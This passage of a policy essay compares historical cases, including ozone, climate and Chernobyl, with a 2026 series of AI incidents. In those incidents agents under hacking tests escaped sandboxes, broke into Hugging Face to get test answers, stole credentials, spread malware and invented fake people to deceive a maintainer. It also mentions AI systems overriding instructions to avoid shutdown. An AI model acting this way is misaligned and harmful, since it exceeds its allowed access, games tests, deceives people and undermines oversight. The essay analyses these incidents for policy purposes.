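| Strontium in milk and teeth, 1950s–61 | Yes | Yes | Children at home and abroad | Yes | Yes, underground tests | Banned atmospheric tests (1963) |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Yes | Disputed | Possibly everyone | Yes | No | Nothing clearly due to the finding |
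| Human influence on climate, 1995 | No | Probably | Unclear | Yes | For much of Europe, but not the US | Binding targets (1997), which the US rejected |
| Later IPCC reports, 2001–21 | Partly | Yes | Everyone, unevenly | Yes | Increasingly | Stricter goals, voluntary cuts (2015) |
| Pakistan flood study, 2022 | Yes | Probably | Pakistanis | Yes | Yes, voluntary payments | Agreed on a loss and damage fund (2022) |

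The remedies column matches the last column best. But these entries are rough judgments, and it is easy to call a remedy affordable once governments have paid for it.

### Vividness

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar tried to explain why the ozone hole alarmed people more than global warming did. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), he assumed that most people know little science, so a threat has to resemble something familiar before they can grasp it. Journalists described the ozone layer as a shield, much like those around the spaceships in *Star Trek*, as Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse* explains, and people already knew that a ship without its shields is exposed to attack. Ungar called the ozone hole a "hot crisis", a risk that feels immediate, concrete and relevant to daily life. He thought global warming lacked both a familiar metaphor and this sense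 of crisis.

According to Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, scientists' warnings about global warming attracted little notice until the summer drought of 1988, and people lost interest as the drought receded. The image of the ozone hole lasted much longer. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* reports that eight in ten Spaniards mistakenly think the hole is the main physical cause of climate change. People can therefore remember an image without understanding the science behind it.

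Ungar was explaining public concern, not why governments sign treaties. "Nuclear winter" was as good a metaphor as any, but neither superpower changed its weapons because of it. The American aerosol ban came seven years before anyone had heard of an ozone hole. Mario Molina still thought the hole mattered. *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, in Science News, quotes him as saying that "we were lucky with the stratospheric ozone problem that something really big happened." Moseman's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action* quotes Jonathan Shanklin, one of the hole's discoverers, on why the public responded. He said that the hole sounded threatening and that thinner ozone was linked to cancer. His last reason was about the burden on the public: "no one was telling them to radically change their way of life."

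Political scientists use the term "focusing events" for sudden, rare and harmful events that draw attention to a problem, though *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that many sudden, rare and harmful events don't draw such attention. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year. Birkland concludes that outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over such a law.

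### Do disasters change climate policy?

*Extreme weather and climate policy* (Rowan, 2022) found that neither natural disasters nor unusual temperatures led governments to adopt policies to cut emissions between 1990 and 2018, which suggests that vivid harm is not enough to change policy. Rowan told the podcast host Matt Grossmann that he had tried ten or eleven measures of climate policy, including the number of climate laws, carbon prices, treaty ratifications and climate finance (Grossmann, 2023, *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*). He also found no difference between democracies and autocracies, or between rich and poor countries.

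Other researchers have found exceptions. Lauri Peterson's *Silver Lining to Extreme Weather Events?* used data from 2008 to 2017 and found that extreme weather prompted climate action, but only in highly functioning democracies. This is hard to reconcile with Rowan's result, so the finding may depend on the years or measures used. Alexander Gazmararian and Helen Milner studied 155 countries from 1990 to 2020 in *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming* (2025) and found that only governments facing the greatest future damage from warming responded to disasters with laws to cut emissions. They argue that a disaster makes warming feel closer, but leaders act only if their country stands to lose from it.

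That fits the idea that governments respond to their own payoffs, but it is discouraging for hopes that the largest emitters will act. In an earlier draft, Gazmararian and Milner (2022) placed the United States and China on the borderline between losing and gaining. Payoffs also don't fully explain why the most vulnerable countries passed climate laws, since many of them emit so little that their own cuts would hardly protect them. Some of those laws may have required little, or may have served other purposes such as attracting aid.

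Climate laws are a hard test of whether disasters change policy, since most of the benefit goes to other countries. Preparing for floods mainly benefits the country that does it, but governments don't reliably prepare more after disasters either. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) used scores from 1 to 5 that 85 governments gave themselves on 22 kinds of preparation, such as early warning. It compared each country's change in score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with how severe and frequent its disasters had been by its own historical standards. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but the average gain was only about a fifth of a point. Countries with unusually bad disasters improved no more than the others, and perhaps slightly less. Governments may overrate themselves, and a few years may be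 too short for slow reforms to show.

A disaster can even leave a government less able to act, because rebuilding takes money and officials' time. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) gives the example of 1990, when eight major storms hit western Europe. Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had far more weather disasters than usual that year, and over the next decade they passed fewer laws to cut emissions than twelve other countries in the region. The difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the paper presents it as an illustration. The number of laws is also a crude measure of policy, since Finland introduced the world's first carbon tax in 1990.

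Disasters create less public pressure for climate policy than campaigners tend to assume. Informed Comment (2025) summarizes a global survey in which people in more disaster-prone countries were mostly no more supportive of climate policies. In a study described by LSE, researchers searched 260,000 press releases from 68 parties in nine countries and found that only Green parties paid more attention to climate change after extreme weather. The geographer Peter Howe told Grossmann that Californians whose electricity was cut off in 2019 to prevent wildfires became more likely to want a petrol generator and less likely to want an electric car, but their opinions on climate change stayed the same.

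### Knowing the cause and knowing the culprit

Scientists can identify the cause of a harm, such as chlorine from CFCs, without identifying which country or company is responsible. Governments need at least a good idea of the cause to limit an activity, but they often don't need to know who is responsible. The Montreal Protocol limited everyone's CFCs, and nobody had to work out whose had destroyed which part of the ozone layer.

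Evidence that identifies who is responsible matters more once there is a rule to enforce. Air measurements that traced CFC-11 emissions to eastern China were useful because China had already banned the chemical. Before then, trying to assign blame can make agreement harder. Rich countries accepted the loss and damage fund only on the understanding that paying into it would not be an admission of liability.

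Scientists identified the virus that causes COVID-19 within weeks, but people still dispute whether it spread from animals or escaped from a laboratory. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, argues that this dispute, on top of the rivalry between the United States and China, was a notable barrier to quick technical cooperation. The right remedy also depends on the origin, since stricter laboratory rules would do little about a virus from a wildlife market. Members of the World Health Organization still agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not taking part. Rich countries had also bought up much of the vaccine supply, and knowing where the virus came from would hardly have changed that.

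Governments sometimes restrict something because of a scare that has little to do with it. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) connects mad cow disease with Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops, although the disease came from feeding cattle meat and bone meal, not from genetic engineering. Opposition to the crops rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans led to an unofficial moratorium in the European Union. The timing doesn't prove that the disease caused the opposition, and news about Dolly the cloned sheep may also have contributed. Europe's farmers could keep growing ordinary crops, so the restrictions did them little harm.

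### Timing and three nuclear accidents

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes happen when people recognize a problem at the same time as experts have a workable solution and politicians have reason to act. He called these brief opportunities policy windows. According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, he also thought that powerful symbols mostly reinforce concerns people already have.

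Nuclear accidents are a useful test because the same body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was in place during all of them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States tightened its rules, and other governments asked for its reports. The IAEA began offering safety reviews to countries that wanted them, but governments did not negotiate a treaty.

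On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. Workers at a Swedish power station detected it two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident. Within about five months, governments agreed on two conventions through the IAEA. One requires countries to give early notice of accidents that could affect others, and the other covers assistance after an accident.

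Chernobyl probably led to treaties when Three Mile Island didn't because it harmed other countries and showed that nobody was obliged to warn them. The IAEA can't explain the difference, since it existed both times, but it probably does explain why the treaties came so quickly. It had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty, and both Cold War blocs already belonged to it. The Option Space points out that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, although the two conventions already existed by then.

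Governments agreed to the two conventions only five months after Chernobyl, but they gave up little by doing so, since neither convention required anyone to close or rebuild a reactor. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum, but that was a national decision. Chernobyl is therefore better evidence that governments can quickly agree to share information than that a disaster will make them give up something they value.

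Kingdon's account also fits ozone, though less neatly than people sometimes suggest. DuPont's substitutes were still years from the market in 1987, although The Option Space writes that the company already had profitable ones before the Montreal Protocol. This points to a weakness in Kingdon's theory, which can explain any outcome afterwards by saying that a solution was ready if a treaty passed or that the politics were wrong if it failed. The theory is more useful when someone can identify a workable proposal and willing governments before the crisis.

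### How politicians respond to research

Researchers can't run experiments on treaties, but they have run them on politicians. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials. In one, 764 officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, and some then saw the result of a real trial. On average, those who saw it moved their estimates towards the result, and moved further if the trial was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

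The second experiment measured what mayors did. Researchers invited mayors from a random subset of 1,818 municipalities to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32 percent of municipalities in the comparison group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by 10 percentage points, but only 38 percent of invited mayors came, so the invitation itself raised it by about 4 points. That is a real effect from a very small effort, though the letters were cheap and simple, and they brought in money.

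Politicians are less open to evidence on questions where they have already taken sides. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reports survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians in which more evidence made them rely more on their existing attitudes, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. American strategists had reacted to the nuclear winter findings in much the same way. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, still think that unambiguous evidence prevails in the long run, because a politician who keeps denying it loses credibility (*Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*).

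None of these experiments tested a policy that would impose large costs on a powerful industry. They suggest that a finding is most likely to change policy when officials have no strong view yet and the response is cheap.

### Were cheap substitutes enough?

A sceptic could say that the cost of the remedy decided the outcome in every one of these cases, and that the evidence only prompted the negotiations. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) comes close to this view. It argues that reliable and profitable substitutes will do more to end greenhouse gas emissions than targets and timetables, and that the likely victims of warming are too poor to pay wealthy emitters to stop. With ozone, rich countries wanted the treaty and could pay poorer ones to join.

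Much of the record supports the sceptic. Governments moved fastest on the chemicals that industry could replace, and they gave up testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but kept the weapons.

But companies expected the substitutes for CFCs to cost more than CFCs, and no government would have made industry pay more without a reason. In the worked example, a substitute that cuts the gain from 4 to 2 ends the activity only if the government knows about the harm. Otherwise the activity would continue for a gain of 2, or even 0.1. So evidence is unnecessary only when the substitute costs less than the original, as solar power now does in some places. DuPont's sudden reversal in March 1988 is the clearest example of the effect of evidence.

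Evidence also affects the cost of a remedy, because companies look for substitutes when they expect limits. The availability of substitutes probably determined how fast governments acted, and for some chemicals whether they acted at all, but that doesn't mean governments would have acted without the science.

### What so few cases can show

Three of the table's eight rows are about ozone and involve many of the same people, so there are only five or six separate cases. That is few compared with the 32 ways in which five conditions, each present or absent, can combine. The cases are also famous because a treaty succeeded or an argument was bitter. A fair sample would include warnings that governments ignored and findings that led to little-known agreements. The Option Space proposes its own list of five conditions and calls the list a rough map of what might matter.

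With that caution, governments do seem to have needed a reason to accept a binding limit. They had to expect to gain more from it than they would lose, or to get something else in return, as Russia did for ratifying Kyoto. They also needed some evidence of harm, but not proof. Vivid evidence helped to get attention, and an existing agency or negotiation made agreement quicker. Negotiations were under way in seven of the eight cases, including the failures, so they weren't sufficient, and the table can't show whether they were necessary.

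Ozone and climate differed in several ways whose effects are impossible to separate. The United States expected ozone loss to do great harm at home and expected the remedy to be cheap. DuPont could sell the substitutes, which lowered the cost of a treaty and gave the company less reason to keep casting doubt on the science. From 1988, negotiators had a fairly definite threshold for chlorine over Antarctica, the kind of knowledge that made students cooperate in the laboratory experiments. Climate negotiators in the 1990s had none of these advantages.

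To tell whether harm at home or the cost of the remedy matters more to governments, we would need a country that faces grave harm and has only an expensive way to prevent it. India may come closest. Its new coal power stations suggest that cost matters more, if its government believes the forecasts of climate harm.

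## The AI incidents of 2026 and how governments responded

In July 2026 the public learned that AI systems built by two American companies had broken into other organizations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. By early December the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and the European Commission was preparing to investigate both companies. But no government had agreed to limit its own development of AI, and some of the diplomacy had begun before anyone reported the break-ins.

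### What the agents did

The systems were agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. They give it practice targets, usually in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet, and switch off the filters that normally block hacking to find out the most the model can do.

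| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests | UK government test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Conduct | Agents broke into the company Hugging Face to get test answers | Agents broke into real organizations in four incidents | Agents tried to plant malicious code and deceive real people |
| Harm | Agents took login details, some internal data and four private code collections | Agents copied user data, deleted records and spread malicious software to 15 systems | None found |
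| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, searching its records | The testers |

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased research model and the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol when agents running on these models escaped their sandbox. The agents worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI (2026) called this an unprecedented cyber incident. Its technical report shows that staff had missed earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from the same kind of test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the problem and resumed testing two days later, and by 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and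 disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records. It reported three intrusions on 30 July and found a fourth in August. In each case, the model was told it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected. Two of the affected organizations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library. It then took login details from one of the systems that installed the software and used them to get into a security company's database.

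The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented fake people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. In its *Incident Report*, AISI wrote that it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without prompting.

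These incidents may be what AI risk researchers call warning shots, which are events or findings short of catastrophe that make a larger future danger believable.

The companies have said their models were responsible, and nobody disputes it. It is also fairly clear that the agents acted as they did to finish the tasks they had been given. It is harder to explain why they went so far. Anthropic at first described the intrusions by its models as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it had relied too heavily on those statements. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

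When Anthropic's researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. AISI reported a more worrying result in October. When it replayed its own scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. The two set-ups differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks that reward cheating contributed to the behaviour, but found no single root cause.

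### A statement and two pauses

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Among them were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wrote that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of their central worries was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control.

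The break-ins probably helped the organizers collect signatures, but the idea was older. Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Some politicians cited the incidents. In a press release on 4 August, the Democratic congressman Gottheimer used them to argue for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In a September statement, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up a shared framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026).

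The companies did slow down briefly. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 18 August 2026). On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, along with hacking tests of unreleased models. Most of this work had resumed by then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explicitly links the pauses in testing to the incidents. It also describes a month-long freeze on changes to training tasks in April, before the company knew of any intrusion, so Anthropic was already worried about some of the same problems.

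The pauses don't show that companies will accept a longer slowdown. OpenAI's agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's, so it had good reason to stop and make repairs whatever its rivals did, as in version (b) of the worked example. A pause of several months would hurt the company far more, and most of the benefit might go to other people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

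### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI before any of this became public. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed, during Trump's visit to Beijing, to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident channel to Chinese officials in New York, through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented it as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. The US kept its export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although they were the issue China most wanted to reopen.

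Xi visited the White House four days later. The two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed on a channel for incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not specify what would count as an incident. If an American company's agents broke into another American company, as happened at Hugging Face, the US government might not have to tell China anything.

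The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by 10 November Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The same article reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human. Nine days later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

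Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent defended these limits and argued that American companies had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States was therefore trying to limit AI development in China without limiting its own. It was aiming for the outcome in the worked example where only the other side restrains itself.

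### Paris, New York and Brussels

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

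António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further on 23 November. He asked countries to create a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), but he cannot make them do it. He had supported the idea of an international AI agency since 2023, so his appeal can't have originated with the incidents.

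The European Commission has more power over the companies. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Since August the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to the companies' internal tests because it exempts research.

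### Which steps the incidents explain

| Step | Date in 2026 | Under way before OpenAI's disclosure? | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on new models | June | Yes | It limited access to finished models |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | 28 July | Partly | No, it asks for tools to do so |
| Company pauses | July and August | No | Yes, for a few weeks |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed in May, set up in September | Yes | No |
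| US–China incident channel | September | Apparently not | No |
| Paris Call | 9 November | Unclear | No |
| Shenzhen understanding | 19 November | A similar pledge existed | No, it covers military use |
| UN appeal | 23 November | Yes, in outline | No |
| EU investigations | Planned for December | The legal powers were | Possibly |

The American government's toughest measure came too early to be a response to the incidents. On 12 June, according to the legal publication Lawfare, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios traces the government's new role as gatekeeper to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Officials therefore acted on evidence of what the models could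 do, before they knew that any had attacked a real company. The earliest intrusion by an Anthropic model had taken place in January, but the company did not discover it until August. Export controls are also used to keep technology from rivals, so safety may not have been the only motive.

The case that the incidents caused a response is strongest for the company pauses and the European investigations. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the incidents as a reason for pausing. In October, the Commission reportedly asked the two companies how they test and contain their models, which is hard to explain without the break-ins. But the Commission is using powers that European governments had already agreed to give it. New evidence seems to have prompted enforcement of an existing rule, as it did with the illegal CFC-11 in China.

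It is harder to tell whether the break-ins led to the US–China channel for AI incidents. Bessent proposed it two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and it was an obvious response to that summer's incidents. But he told reporters it was about transparency between the top two AI powers, and the internal documents that could settle the question are not public. The dialogue agreed in May might still have produced some kind of channel without the break-ins.

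Trade and rivalry also gave both governments reasons to want a successful summit. A tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls were both due to expire on 10 November, and the leaders extended the tariff truce to January 2027. Agreeing to exchange warnings about AI was an easy way to show progress when they could not agree on chips. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators suspected Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

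Elections seem less important. The September summit came about six weeks before the American midterms, but nothing public connects the AI agreement to the campaign. After the Republicans lost, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) thought a deal on farm exports could help Trump in agricultural states, but considered AI one of the harder subjects to make progress on.

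The incidents may have given two governments a reason to exchange warnings, much as Chernobyl did in 1986, but they have not led either government to slow its own AI development. A channel for warnings could still be useful if it stops one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, and Bessent gave preventing misunderstandings as one of the dialogue's purposes. The channel would make an escape less likely only if the governments also used it to share ways of preventing one.

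### The case against slowing down

American officials had dismissed warnings about AI well before July. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". By September 2026 the administration was willing to discuss risks, but it still objected to international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

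An official who wants to play down the incidents has some good arguments. All of them happened in tests where the developers had removed safeguards and told the models to hack something. AISI urged caution because it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and that its intrusions would not have happened if the test environments had been properly sealed. On this view, the remedy is to make tests more secure, which the companies have already begun to do.

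OpenAI had sealed its environment, but the agents still got out. Better security would have helped and should make a repeat less likely, but developers will need to keep improving it as models get better at hacking. Newer Claude models also behaved better, but they still took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time in Anthropic's imitation of one incident, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

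The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not wait. Axios describes a fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, whose freely downloadable models are catching up. This is a good argument against the United States slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against "Pacing the Frontier", which calls for international tools that would let companies and countries slow down together and check that the others were doing so. Those tools don't exist yet, and Kratsios's position makes them harder to build.

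Officials' estimates of China's progress also affect how risky they think a pause would be. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If he is right, a short pause would carry less risk of the United States falling behind than the argument about China suggests. But Chinese companies can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them or renting better ones abroad, so a lead in chips may not mean an equal lead in models.

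Others suspect that companies issue warnings because they benefit from them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and Nolan writes that they appeared to be competing to look attentive to safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company also helped word the employees' statement.

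These motives are plausible, but they don't explain everything the companies disclosed. Anthropic reported intrusions that some of the victims had not noticed, and later published an assessment that made its model look worse than its first account had. OpenAI deserves less credit for its first announcement, because Hugging Face had already gone public and called the police. Governments also don't have to rely only on the companies' accounts, since AISI, which has no commercial stake, saw similar behaviour in its own test. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer even though DuPont hoped to sell replacements for them.

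Both companies have also brought in METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's agreement gives METR at least eight weeks to read the company's records and interview employees, who may share confidential information.

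## What kinds of AI evidence could lead states to restrain themselves

After the break-ins of 2026, companies paused some work for a few weeks and governments agreed to exchange warnings, but no state slowed its own AI development. Other evidence might do more, depending on which of a government's expected gains or losses it changes.

| Evidence | What it can change for a government | Closest counterpart | Best current example |
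|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of dangerous behaviour | Confidence that the harm is real | The 1974 theory that CFCs destroy ozone | AI systems overriding instructions to avoid shutdown |
| Incident with real harm | The expected harm, and sometimes who suffers it | Chernobyl | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Proof that a system would harm the state that built it | The harm from its own activity | Nuclear winter | None yet |
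| Location of a dangerous capability threshold | Whether one more step could bring disaster | The chlorine level that opens the ozone hole | None, only cautious guesses |
| Forensic attribution to a model | The chance of being blamed | Tracing CFC-11 to eastern China | The OpenAI–METR investigation |
| Cheap safety measures, or ways to check compliance | The cost of restraint, and the fear of being cheated | CFC substitutes, and detecting nuclear tests | Plans to track AI chips |

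### Demonstrations and incidents

In version (b) of the worked example, a government must be 80 percent sure of the harm before it will stop alone, but only 40 percent sure before it wants a treaty. A laboratory demonstration that raised its confidence from 30 to 60 percent could make it want a treaty without making it willing to stop alone.

The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that AI systems in laboratories had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down, according to the news outlet Rudaw. The United States acted on Molina and Rowland's ozone theory when it had only laboratory evidence. But chlorine reacts the same way in a flask as in the stratosphere, while an AI system's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and the situation it appears to be in. Officials can always object, sometimes correctly, that the experimenters set up the situation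 to produce the result.

Real incidents are harder to dismiss. The Hugging Face break-in mainly involved two American companies, and nobody died. An AI incident that hurt people in several countries would be more like Chernobyl, though even Chernobyl only led governments to promise to warn each other about nuclear accidents and help when they happen.

### Harm to the builder, and where it begins

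Evidence that an advanced AI system would harm the country that built it could do more to encourage restraint, because it would make winning the race less attractive. Suppose a government values leading in AI at 20, a rival's lead at −10, and losing control of an AI system at −100, whoever built it. If the rival has stopped, the government gains by continuing only if the chance of losing control is below one in six. If the rival will continue anyway and runs the same risk, the government does better by building the system first, unless loss of control is certain. So even very alarming evidence might produce a coordination game, in which each side would stop only if it trusted the other to stop too.

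Nuclear winter research gave governments a similar reason not to launch a first strike, but they could accept it and still keep their missiles. AI agents have already done damage while their developers were testing them, so proof that a system would seriously harm the country building it would be a reason not to build it at all. Nobody has that proof. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own systems, but that hardly threatened the United States.

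*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two AI companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both companies' profits. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they can't reliably see whether the other has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to quit first. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said much the same in public about wanting to stop if others do. *Racing to Ruin* reports that DeepMind's chief answered "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

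A known threshold would make it easier for states to trust each other, as it did for the students in the laboratory experiments, but no threshold is known for AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². They suggest low limits because "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow.

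Even a correct computing threshold would go out of date, because better algorithms let developers build a more capable system with the same amount of computing. Two parts per billion of chlorine, by contrast, have the same effect in any year.

### Blame, cost and checking

In August, OpenAI and the evaluator METR published a joint investigation of the escaped agents. It found that training had taught the agents to cheat on tasks and to coordinate with one another (Linford, 2026, *Outside Auditors Open Up OpenAI's Agent Escape*). Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI. Careless training becomes more expensive for a developer if governments or victims can make the developer pay for such harm.

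Attribution is less useful between states for now. Scientists traced CFC-11 emissions to China using air monitors outside the country, and China had already banned the chemical. Outsiders investigating an AI incident usually need the developer's records, and no treaty limits AI training. Identifying a model that anyone can download also would not show who misused it.

Cheap safety measures, such as better-sealed test environments for AI, are the easiest to adopt, as the early ban on CFC spray cans showed. But unlike CFC substitutes, which replaced the harmful product, better-sealed environments let companies keep building more capable agents. Evidence that such measures work could even weaken the case for slowing AI development.

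Evidence that governments can check one another's compliance might help more. Scher and colleagues think such checks are possible because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Their proposed treaty would have intelligence agencies and police find existing chips, and would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites.

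In 1963 governments banned the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance and left out underground tests, which needed inspectors to verify. AI training is more like an underground test. It is hard to tell from outside a data centre what the chips are computing, so under the proposed treaty inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. A device that could prove a chip was not training a banned model, without revealing anything else, might therefore do more to encourage restraint than another frightening incident.

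### When a warning speeds up a race

Evidence that an AI model is dangerous can make other countries hurry to build their own. A model that finds security flaws nobody had noticed for decades is dangerous, but rival governments would also want one. The ozone hole created no such incentive because nobody could use it against a rival.

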